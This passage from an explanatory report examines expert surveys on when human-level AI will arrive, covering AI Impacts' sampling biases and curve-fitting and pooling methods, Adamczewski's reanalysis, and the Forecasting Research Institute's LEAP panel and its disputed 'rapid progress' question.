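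Other researchers don't respond because they disapprove of such surveys. A very small informal poll suggested that this could be true of about 10% of non-respondents, an estimate Grace thinks is too high. Even if all of these people saw no chance of HLMI within 20 years, and the other non-respondents had the same views as respondents, the average probability would fall only from 34.7% to about 32%. It would fall to 20% only if non-respondents as a group were much more sceptical than respondents, including the great majority who were presumably just busy. That seems unlikely, though nobody has ruled it out.

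The trend in the forecasts is easier to defend than the dates themselves. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the response rate hardly changed. Non-response could explain this shift only if the kind of person who answers had changed dramatically in little more than a year. The further five-year shift in 2024 is less reliable because the response rate dropped by a third in the same period.

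### Researchers at frontier companies

According to Portfolio.hu, the organisers of the 2024 round think researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

Their absence probably makes the survey's dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and universities including Berkeley and Princeton. The academics were more sceptical that AI would lead to explosive growth. The interviewers didn't ask the HLMI question in AI Impacts' form, so the interviews suggest the direction of the bias but not its size.

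Restoring these researchers to their proper share of the sample would probably change the average forecast only slightly. Suppose they make up 2% of respondents but should make up 10%, and they give HLMI an 80% chance within 20 years while everyone else gives it 35%. Correcting their share would raise the average by less than four percentage points. Their underrepresentation is therefore a minor problem if the aim is to describe the field as a whole.

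It is a much bigger problem if company researchers know something that the others don't. In the same interviews, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a typical conference author will be judging progress from older public systems, and a forecaster would have reason to give company researchers far more weight than their numbers alone would justify. But many of these researchers presumably chose to work at companies trying to build very advanced AI because they already expected it soon. Their predicted dates reflect that selection as well as any private knowledge, and a survey can't easily separate the two.

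Recruiting them directly creates another problem, selection bias. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. Safety team members are overrepresented, and those who agreed to take part were mainly people with something to say. AI Impacts' publication rule avoids this kind of selection but misses many of the people Palisade reached.

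### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

Publishing a paper on machine learning doesn't show that a person can predict when machines will outperform people at everything. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical influences on progress. Sarma and colleagues add that no expert can have a track record on AGI itself, so there is no direct way to tell whose probabilities to trust.

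The difference between the two date formats is the clearest sign of a problem. People with a settled view would not halve their timelines because the question was reversed. Respondents may also be poor at expressing small probabilities, and Grace discusses the worry that someone who says 5% means something far smaller. On the HLMI question, this would mostly affect the early part of the curve, including the 2023 estimate of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

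Changes in the answers over time suggest that many respondents rely on a general impression of AI. Between 2022 and 2023, predictions for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by an average of only one year, while the date for HLMI, which requires doing every task, moved earlier by 13. Of the 18 tasks that also had predictions from 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, although HLMI had an earlier one. People could have become more optimistic about the hardest tasks and less so about easier ones, but this pattern would be surprising if respondents worked out the HLMI date by thinking about which tasks remained.

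Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, goes further and argues that the 2023 answers don't form a consistent set of probabilities. One of his examples is the median estimate of 10% for the chance that AI will be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI. He thinks the figure should be close to 100%, because a machine able to do everything better than a person would already be vastly better. He is right that 10% looks low. A system that only just beats people at its weakest task would probably be far ahead of them at most others, and it would have had two more years to improve. But the definition of HLMI doesn't require a large margin, so a low figure isn't a logical error. Medians also don't have to fit together as one person's beliefs would, especially when different people answered different questions.

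Grace defends the survey by arguing that people who make AI policy already rely on guesses about its future. Without trustworthy models, she says, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She treats the results as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful analysis. On this view, the surveys show what researchers believe, for example that a large share of them take seriously the possibility of HLMI within a few decades. But the survey gives forecasters little reason to prefer 2042 as a median year to, say, 2035 or 2055.

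### Old answers in new publications

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, about 21 months later. The delay makes the dates less important, because they have been changing quickly. The HLMI date fell by five years in the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. If researchers' views kept moving at that pace, a survey in September 2026 would have given a date around 2034 or 2035. Portfolio.hu remarks that the delay doesn't make the answers less important, which may be fair for some of the other results.

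This extrapolation is only a rough guide to how stale the answers could be, because opinion doesn't move at a steady pace. The date had shifted by just one year between 2016 and 2022. A forecaster also can't treat the expected drift as evidence about AI. Any good reasons to think that researchers will soon give earlier dates should change the forecast directly. It is better to start from the 2024 curve and ask what has happened since December 2024 that would have surprised its respondents.

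Survey data can be older than the publication date suggests. The 2023 answers appeared in a preprint in January 2024 and in a peer-reviewed article in October 2025. A writer who cites the article as a 2025 estimate is using opinions that researchers formed less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

### Why respondents disagree

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. This is one of the most consistent patterns in the series, and no one knows why it occurs. The two groups might have different information about AI, work in different areas or understand the question differently. A forecaster would need to respond differently to each explanation, and knowing where people studied doesn't help to choose between them.

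In 2023, AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI. Of the 671 who answered, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". Respondents' dates for HLMI varied widely, so some of those who said "not much" may not realise how unusual their views are. But the question didn't define the answers in years, so a respondent could regard a difference of two decades as "not much".

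Another question, which came closer to respondents' reasoning, asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of a given input, such as research effort, funding or training data. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Answers like these could show whether people who expect HLMI soon also think that progress depends mainly on computing. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%. Organisers cannot notice and correct such a misunderstanding while someone is filling in a short web form.

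*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 researchers, a format that allows follow-up questions about what a person means. The researchers mostly expected the same early steps, in which AI agents get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers of AI. Their predictions diverged after that point. This is more informative than a spread of dates, because it suggests that two people can agree about the next few years of progress and still be decades apart on HLMI. If so, good results on coding tests would do little to settle their disagreement, and evidence on how much faster research goes once AI does most of it would be more useful to a forecaster.

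With only 25 participants, the interviews can't show how common each view is among thousands of researchers, but survey organisers could use them to write better questions. They could ask a large sample whether they expect autonomous AI developers, by what year, and how much these would speed up further progress, then compare the answers with the dates those people give for HLMI. They could also show a random half of respondents an argument or piece of evidence before asking everyone for a date. If both halves gave similar dates, that consideration probably wasn't why respondents disagreed.

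## Turning many answers into one probability

AI Impacts calculated the published 50% date for HLMI in its 2023 survey, 2047, from answers about other years. A different calculation on the same answers would give a different date. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, attributed the previous round's headline date to "a complicated aggregate forecast".

AI Impacts cleans the answers, fits a curve to each respondent's answers, and averages the curves. The averaging matters most, because reasonable methods can give results decades apart.

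### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives three points on a cumulative curve. In 2023, for example, the median answers for HLMI among people who saw the fixed-probabilities format were 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Before using the answers, Grace and colleagues removed those from 196 people who had given a lower probability for a later deadline, which is impossible on a cumulative curve. If someone typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, the researchers subtracted 2023. They entered "never" and "infinity" as 100,000,000 years.

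The organisers need a curve to estimate probabilities for years between the three points, such as 2047, and to combine answers to different questions. The fixed-years format used horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI but 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation of labor (FAOL), because of a mistake in an earlier survey.

Grace and colleagues use a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. If x is the number of years after the survey, the probability density is

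f(x) = x^(k−1) · e^(−x/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The cumulative probability F(x) is the area under f from 0 to x. For a respondent who gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for x₁, x₂ and x₃ years, the software chooses the k and θ that minimise the squared error:

(p₁ − F(x₁))² + (p₂ − F(x₂))² + (p₃ − F(x₃))²

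### What the fitted curve distorts

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, k and θ. Any two points fix both, so the curve passes through a third point only by chance.

Suppose a respondent says 10% within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. The gamma curve through the 3-year and 20-year points has k very close to 1, so HLMI has nearly the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every 20 years and is about 1/32 after 100 years, so the curve gives about 97% where the respondent said 90%. The fitting software can leave this error at the 100-year point or spread it over the three points, but no gamma curve matches all three answers exactly.

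Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve fits badly, it tends to match two of the respondent's three answers and miss the third, which in his examples is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The fitted odds (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) were 777 times the respondent's own.

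The squared error causes this, because it treats the gap between 90% and 99.98% as about the same size as the gap between 50% and 60%. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which for an answer p and a fitted value q is

−[p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)]

Measured as the excess over a perfect match, the log loss penalises a fit that turns 90% into 99.98% about 26 times as heavily as one that turns 50% into 60%. He also replaces the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The mathematics behind these curves is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves so that others can repeat the rest of his analysis.

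The pooled curve barely moves when Adamczewski changes the error measure or the family of curves, even though using squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. He suggests that this is because most fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it. The gamma curve is therefore tolerable for estimating the pooled result, though it poorly represents what some individuals believe.

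### Four ways to pool the curves

Call respondent i's probability for year t Fᵢ(t), and the number of respondents n. AI Impacts takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

AI Impacts describes the result as an "equal mixture" of the individual distributions. This mixture gives the right probability for someone who thinks one respondent's distribution is correct but has no idea whose.

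The median rule sorts the n probabilities for each year and takes the middle one.

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability into odds, oᵢ = Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)), multiplies them, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

O(t) = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P(t) = O(t) / (1 + O(t))

Analysts can also fix a probability q and average the years. If tᵢ(q) is the year in which respondent i's curve reaches q, the pooled curve reaches q in the year

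T(q) = [t₁(q) + t₂(q) + … + tₙ(q)] / n

Five invented experts show how far apart these rules can be:

| Expert | Probability within 20 years | Probability within 60 years | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 98% | 10 |
| B | 60% | 95% | 15 |
| C | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| D | 10% | 30% | 100 |
| E | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5,000 |

For the 20-year deadline, the arithmetic mean is (80 + 60 + 30 + 10 + 0.1) / 5, or 36%. The median is C's 30%. The odds are 4, 1.5, 0.43, 0.11 and 0.001, which multiply to about 0.000286. Their geometric mean is the fifth root of that, 0.196, which converts to a probability of 0.196 / 1.196, or 16%. The mean of the experts' 50% dates is 5,165 / 5, or 1,033 years.

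| Pooling rule | Probability within 20 years | Probability within 60 years | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 36% | 59% | between 20 and 60 |
| Median | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 55% | between 20 and 60 |
| Average of years | under 50% | under 50% | 1,033 |

At 20 years, the median is below the arithmetic mean because most experts give low probabilities and a few high ones raise the mean. At 60 years, the median is above the mean because most experts give high probabilities and a few low ones lower the mean. Adamczewski found this pattern for all six milestones he plotted, from truck driving to HLMI. Pooling by median therefore produces a steeper curve, which looks more confident even though the experts are no more certain.

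The rules also respond differently to extreme answers. If E's 20-year probability fell from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the mean would still be 36% and the median 30%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 16% to 5%. That drop would be reasonable if E had strong evidence for such a low figure but not if E had been careless with small numbers, and a short survey doesn't show which is the case.

### Zeros, certainties and enormous dates

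If E answers 0%, E's odds are zero, so the product is zero and the pooled probability is 0%, whatever the other four answer. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%. If one expert answers 0% and another answers 100%, however, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

These answers are common in the survey. At least 15% of the people asked in 2023 for the probability of FAOL within 20 years said 0%. Many fitted curves also get so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. The geometric mean of odds is therefore useless on this data for nearly every year.

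One possible fix is winsorising, which replaces probabilities beyond chosen limits with the limits themselves. The five experts' 20-year figure becomes 24% with limits of 1% and 99%, and 33% with limits of 10% and 90%. Because the result depends largely on the analyst's choice of limits, Adamczewski rejects the method for headline figures. He still uses it to show how much the arithmetic mean discounts confident answers. On the survey data, the arithmetic mean roughly equals the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. He finds those limits extreme, since half of the respondents had to give dates for those same probabilities.

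Averaging years fails because a few very distant dates can greatly raise the mean, and no answer can be earlier than the survey to offset them. Without E, the experts' average 50% date would be 41 years away, not 1,033. The distortion is much larger in the real answers. Among people who saw the fixed-probabilities format in 2023, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, while the median was 20. For FAOL, the mean was about 784,000 and the median was 70. Among about 390 people, three answers of "never", each entered as 100,000,000 years, would be enough to produce a mean of that size.

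If Grace and colleagues had entered "never" as a billion years, the FAOL mean could have been about ten times larger. Their own method avoids this problem because a curve adds nothing to the average probability for 2047 whether it stays near zero for 100 million years or a billion. They report that the value they chose made no difference to their analysis. The geometric mean of years, which is 79 for the five experts, is less sensitive to very large values, but Adamczewski rejects it too because it has problems like those of the geometric mean of odds.

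The median still works when some dates are extremely late, and it gives the same curve whether analysts apply it to years or to probabilities. Adamczewski thought this equivalence was probably a theorem but hadn't looked for a proof. It can be shown for an odd number of experts with continuously rising curves. The median probability is at least 50% in a given year exactly when more than half of the experts have reached 50% by then, which is also exactly when the median of their 50% dates has been reached. The same holds for any other probability. With an even number of experts, the two curves can differ slightly because analysts usually average the two middle values.

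### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski resampled the smaller FAOL group to give the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight in his combined curve for the 2023 survey. He also used flexible curves and the median.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

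(For the FAOL median, Grace and colleagues published 2116, not the 2110 in Adamczewski's table.)

When Adamczewski applies his method to HLMI and FAOL separately, the 50% dates are very similar to the original ones. The later combined date of 2073 therefore comes mainly from giving the FAOL group half of the weight, which is a decision about what the question meant rather than a statistical one.

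The median rule has more effect at the two ends of the curve. The original HLMI curve gives 50% by 2047, and the original FAOL curve is already above 10% by then. An equal-weight average of the two would give at least 30% by 2048, whereas Adamczewski's combined curve gives 20%. For 2110, the average is about 65%, but his combined curve passes 80% in 2103. That is earlier than the original HLMI curve reaches 80%, even though the combined curve includes a group with much later dates.

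The 2843 date for FAOL shows how the arithmetic mean can mislead at high probabilities. If a fifth of respondents stay near 0%, the mean can't rise above about 80%, even if everyone else answers 100%. The year in which it reaches 80% therefore depends almost entirely on the most sceptical respondents, which makes that date unsuitable for planning.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that each change is an improvement:

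| Change | Effect | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of answers | High, on how readers understand the result | Very high |
| Combine HLMI and FAOL | High, on how readers understand the result | Moderate |
| Pool by median | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Use flexible curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

The announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, describes several improvements over the earlier analysis, which is more positive than the analyst's own ratings of his choices. He has high confidence in the flexible curves, but they hardly affect the results. The median affects them a lot, and he has very low confidence in it. He chose it because it conveniently gives the same result in both directions, and he considers the arithmetic mean a reasonable alternative. His date of 2073 therefore shows how far a careful analyst's choices can move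 the estimate, rather than correcting the earlier date of 2047.

The median also has a weakness that matters for FAOL. When answers split into two camps, a tiny change in who responds can reverse the median forecast. Suppose 51 experts give an event a 2% chance and 49 give it 98%. The median is 2%. If two of the 51 switch to 98%, the median jumps to 98%, while the mean rises only from 49% to 51%.

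The arithmetic mean seems the better default for a single probability to use in a decision. It works with answers of 0% and 100%, changes gradually as the answers change, and has a clear meaning for someone with no reason to prefer one respondent to another. The median is more useful when many of the extreme answers are probably mistakes.

### The spread behind the pooled figure

Adamczewski's combined curve gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048. The middle half of the respondents' individual curves range from 1% to 60% for that year. For 2103, the combined curve gives 80%, and the middle half range from 25% to 100%.

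The spread was just as striking in the previous round. *2022 AI expert survey results* observes that for almost any combination of date and probability, somebody more or less endorses it. Adamczewski tried plotting the range that contains 95% of the individual curves, but it covered nearly the whole chart, so he shows the middle half, which was the widest range that was still informative.

Some of this spread comes from how the survey asked its questions. Adamczewski's range combines people who answered about tasks with people who answered about occupations, and people who gave dates with people who gave probabilities. Each difference in wording shifts the answers, so he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. But the spread is still very large among people who saw identical questions. When the fixed-years group gave the probability of HLMI within 20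 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. For FAOL, the middle 70% ran from 0% to 30%.

A pooled figure is especially misleading for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, where the answers cluster near 0% and 100%. The original pooled curve doesn't reach 50% until the following century, and in both years it falls between the clusters, where there are few respondents. Many researchers think FAOL almost certainly won't have happened by then, and many others think it almost certainly will, but someone who reads that experts give it a 40% chance would naturally imagine a field that is unsure.

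Respondents' views may be less extreme than the clusters on the chart. The survey didn't ask about 2080 or 2100, so the probabilities for those years come from fitted curves. Gamma curves sometimes turn a 90% answer into near-certainty, and flexible curves might show somewhat more doubt within each cluster.

Taking the median probability for each year may produce a curve that matches no respondent's forecast. Each year's median is close to an actual respondent's probability, but it may be a different respondent each time. One person might give the median probability for 2040 because they expect slow, steady progress, and another might give it for 2080 because they expect a long delay and then a sudden breakthrough.

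Averaging the curves also hides how much of the pooled uncertainty is disagreement. For the arithmetic mean, the variance of the pooled arrival date is a sum of two parts:

pooled variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual mean dates

Suppose everyone in one group gives a forecast with the same expected date and a standard deviation of 10 years. In another group, each person's forecast has a standard deviation of 6 years, but their expected dates have a standard deviation of 8 years. Both pooled distributions have a standard deviation of 10 years, because 6² + 8² = 10², even though only the people in the second group disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecast each accounted for roughly half of the variation across the panel's questions.

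### When to report the spread

A single probability is enough for someone who must decide now and can't learn more before deciding. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a $40 million loss if full automation became feasible by 2048. It is worth buying if the probability is above 25%. Averaging the original HLMI and FAOL curves gives at least 30%, which would justify buying it, but Adamczewski's combined curve gives 20%, which would not. For this decision, the reader needs to know the pooling rule more than the spread of answers.

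The spread is useful when the decision can wait or the reader can investigate. The precaution is worth $400,000 if the probability is 1% and $24 million if it is 60%. A quarter of the experts are below 1% and a quarter are above 60%, so a planner has good reason to find out what they disagree about before spending $10 million. The spread is also a reason not to put too much trust in small changes. A forecast's move from 20% to 25% is small compared with the 59 percentage points that the middle half of the answers covers.

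A 95% confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the average answer, so it doesn't show how much individual answers vary. Adamczewski leaves it off his chart and instead shades the middle half of the individual curves.

He also recommends never reducing the survey to its 50% date. His short version gives a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and his fuller version adds the middle half of the answers for each year. Both are good models for other surveys. His shortest version says only that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This is too short because it omits the 20% chance of an earlier date, which many people planning for transformative AI most need to know.

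When answers form two clusters, even a range hides them, so a survey should report the share of respondents in each. It should also publish the individual answers and the code, as AI Impacts did for 2023, so that readers can apply another pooling rule. Adamczewski says AI Impacts plans to use his code for later rounds. The code can pool by mean or by median, so anyone comparing dates from different rounds should first check that the rounds used the same rule.

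## Using a standing panel of experts and forecasters

A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly and asks them to explain their answers, so it can show who changed their mind and why. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has worked this way since June 2025. Comparing the results of AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys can't show this, because at least 2,040 of the 2,778 people who took the 2023 survey had not taken the earlier one.

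### Members, pay and comparison groups

The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 work in AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Unlike AI Impacts, LEAP looks for prominent people policymakers are likely to consult, such as highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models and think-tank researchers. This brings in people a survey of conference authors would miss. For example, 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

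LEAP's lists held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people, or 7%, completed a survey. Invited experts could also recommend others. The institute found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The institute therefore gives more weight to underrepresented groups, so that each lab employee counts about double. The weighting hardly changes the results, and like AI Impacts' demographic checks, it can't correct for any difference in views between lab employees who took part and those who declined.

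LEAP members do much more work than respondents to a one-off survey. Each month they get five or six questions with background information and past data, and write a short explanation of each forecast. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and superforecasters earn $1,000. LEAP also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as AI Impacts' survey takes.

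The background information helps people who don't know the figures, but it can also mislead them. In one question, panelists read that workers used generative AI in 2% of American work hours. A later version of the source put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, and it might have been higher if panelists had been given a higher starting figure.

LEAP puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-range questions, and to about 1,400 members of the public. The superforecasters were not chosen for knowledge of AI, so comparing them with the experts gives some idea of how much that knowledge affects forecasts. In the first three waves, the superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. The public expected considerably less. For example, its median forecast for the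 share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 10%.

The four kinds of expert did not differ systematically either. Economists and computer scientists gave similar answers as groups, although individuals within each group disagreed widely. The spread of forecasts therefore doesn't come from economists being more sceptical than computer scientists.

### Asking the same people again

The institute repeated one of its original questions in wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists estimated how likely AI is to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The scale is the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

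Levels 9 and 10 together are close to the definition of transformative AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts in wave 8 gave them an average probability of 35%, and superforecasters gave them 31.5%. The experts' average in wave 1 was 32%.

Because 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, the institute could compare each person's two forecasts. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed much more. Among participants who answered twice, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Surveying different people each time would have shown the small average rise but not these individual changes.

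One problem with a panel is that members drop out. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% before the third. If those who left were mainly people who found the subject overblown, the remaining members' answers would misrepresent expert opinion, even though the changes in their own views would be real. Members can also compare their forecasts with the panel's published results, which may help them correct mistakes but makes their later forecasts less independent.

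### What the written reasons add

Expert explanations averaged 92 words in the first three waves. They are most useful when people draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports on wave 9, describes a question about when the American, British or EU authorities would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Some forecasters expected this soon because Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected it later argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary. A similar decision by another company could therefore move the two groups' forecasts further apart.

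The institute also uses panelists' written answers to design new questions, which a one-off survey can't do. In wave 1, it asked panelists to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. Their answers included invented facts, shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding, and a lack of long-term memory. In wave 2, the institute listed the common answers and asked what share of the panel would still consider each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030.

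### The panel's forecast for AGI

Wave 8 asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, and when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

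This is easier to satisfy than HLMI in some ways. Machines can fail at a tenth of the tasks, leave out physical work and cost more than people. But a company that built such a system and kept it for internal use would not meet the definition. (A footnote in the institute's post describes the standard as "top human performance", which is harder than the 90th percentile.)

Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does.

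| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that most panelists agree before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if they do | 2050 | 2047 |

On the same assumption, the experts' forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If the institute used its normal method, each year is the median of the individual experts' answers for that probability, so the 26-year range describes how uncertain a typical expert is. It does not measure disagreement among experts, whose answers could be spread over more or less than 26 years.

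The superforecasters also expected a nearer milestone slightly sooner than the experts did. In Wave 8, respondents made forecasts about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened, the time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

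### Removing the condition

A headline that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century. To include it, multiply the two answers:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, given before 2100)

For 2050 this gives 80% × 50% = 40%. The experts' other answers convert in the same way:

| Deadline | Assuming agreement before 2100 | Without that assumption |
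|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median year is therefore later than 2050. It is the year when the conditional curve reaches 62.5%, since 80% × 62.5% = 50%. If the curve rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that year is around 2057. For superforecasters, the 40% point comes in 2047.

These figures are approximate, because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given it to the other. Three invented panelists show how much this can matter:

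| Panelist | Before 2100 | By 2050, given before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the three panelists' own probabilities is 16%. The two figures would match if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, with those who think AGI most likely also expecting it soonest. The real panel probably follows roughly this pattern, since most reasons for expecting AGI early are also reasons for expecting it at all. If so, 40% is a reasonable estimate. The institute could calculate the exact figure by multiplying each person's two answers before pooling them.

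The 40% is also a forecast of the panel's verdict. Most panelists might not agree that AGI exists until years after a system first meets the definition, or they might agree too early. The institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years, so the panel may no longer exist in 2050, and forecasters have to imagine what it would conclude. An estimate of the probability that AGI itself exists by 2050 should probably be a little above 40% to allow for slow recognition.

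The AGI answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, yet the average expert gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The first figure comes from medians and the second is an average, which could account for part of the gap. The answers are compatible in any case, because AI could transform society without beating professionals in every desk job. The Richter-scale answer is more relevant for someone who needs a probability of transformative AI, although it has no precise test.

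### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In wave 1, LEAP described three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and as good as or better than the best humans in most areas in the rapid one. On average, panelists predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best match for reality and 28% would choose "slow", leaving 49% for "moderate". The white paper first reported these shares as the chances of the scenarios, as did the institute's post introducing LEAP.

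In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) first objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher with occasional help, and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Bouchard thought this much progress by 2030 very unlikely, and worried that calling it "slow" would lead panelists to expect more. A co-author of the white paper replied that "best match" also covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points are reasonable, but they mean a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects almost no progress or someone who expects a good deal.

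Bouchard's more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the white paper had mixed up three quantities. The survey asked for the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". A footnote described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose it, and the main text gave them as the probability of rapid progress itself. If the authors could confuse these, panelists probably did too, especially since the question with its scenarios filled three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster said that he had.

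The link between the share and the probability depends on how the institute scores the answers. It uses squared error, which people minimise by giving their expected share:

expected share = P(rapid) × share if rapid + P(not rapid) × share if not rapid

If everyone on the panel would recognise rapid progress and nobody would report it mistakenly, the shares are 100% and 0%, and the expected share equals the probability. But panelists may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario fits best. Here are two invented panelists who both answer 23%:

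| | First panelist | Second panelist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 40% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | 68% | 53% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | 18% | 3% |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% |

The first panelist calculates 0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 18%, and the second calculates 0.4 × 53% + 0.6 × 3%. Both get 23%, even though the second thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the first does.

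Someone with an expected share of 23% would contradict themselves by giving more than a 46% chance that at least half of the panel will choose "rapid", because even a 47% chance of a 50% share would bring the expected share to 23.5%. The answer therefore leaves a possible range from 0% to 46%, which is too wide for most purposes.

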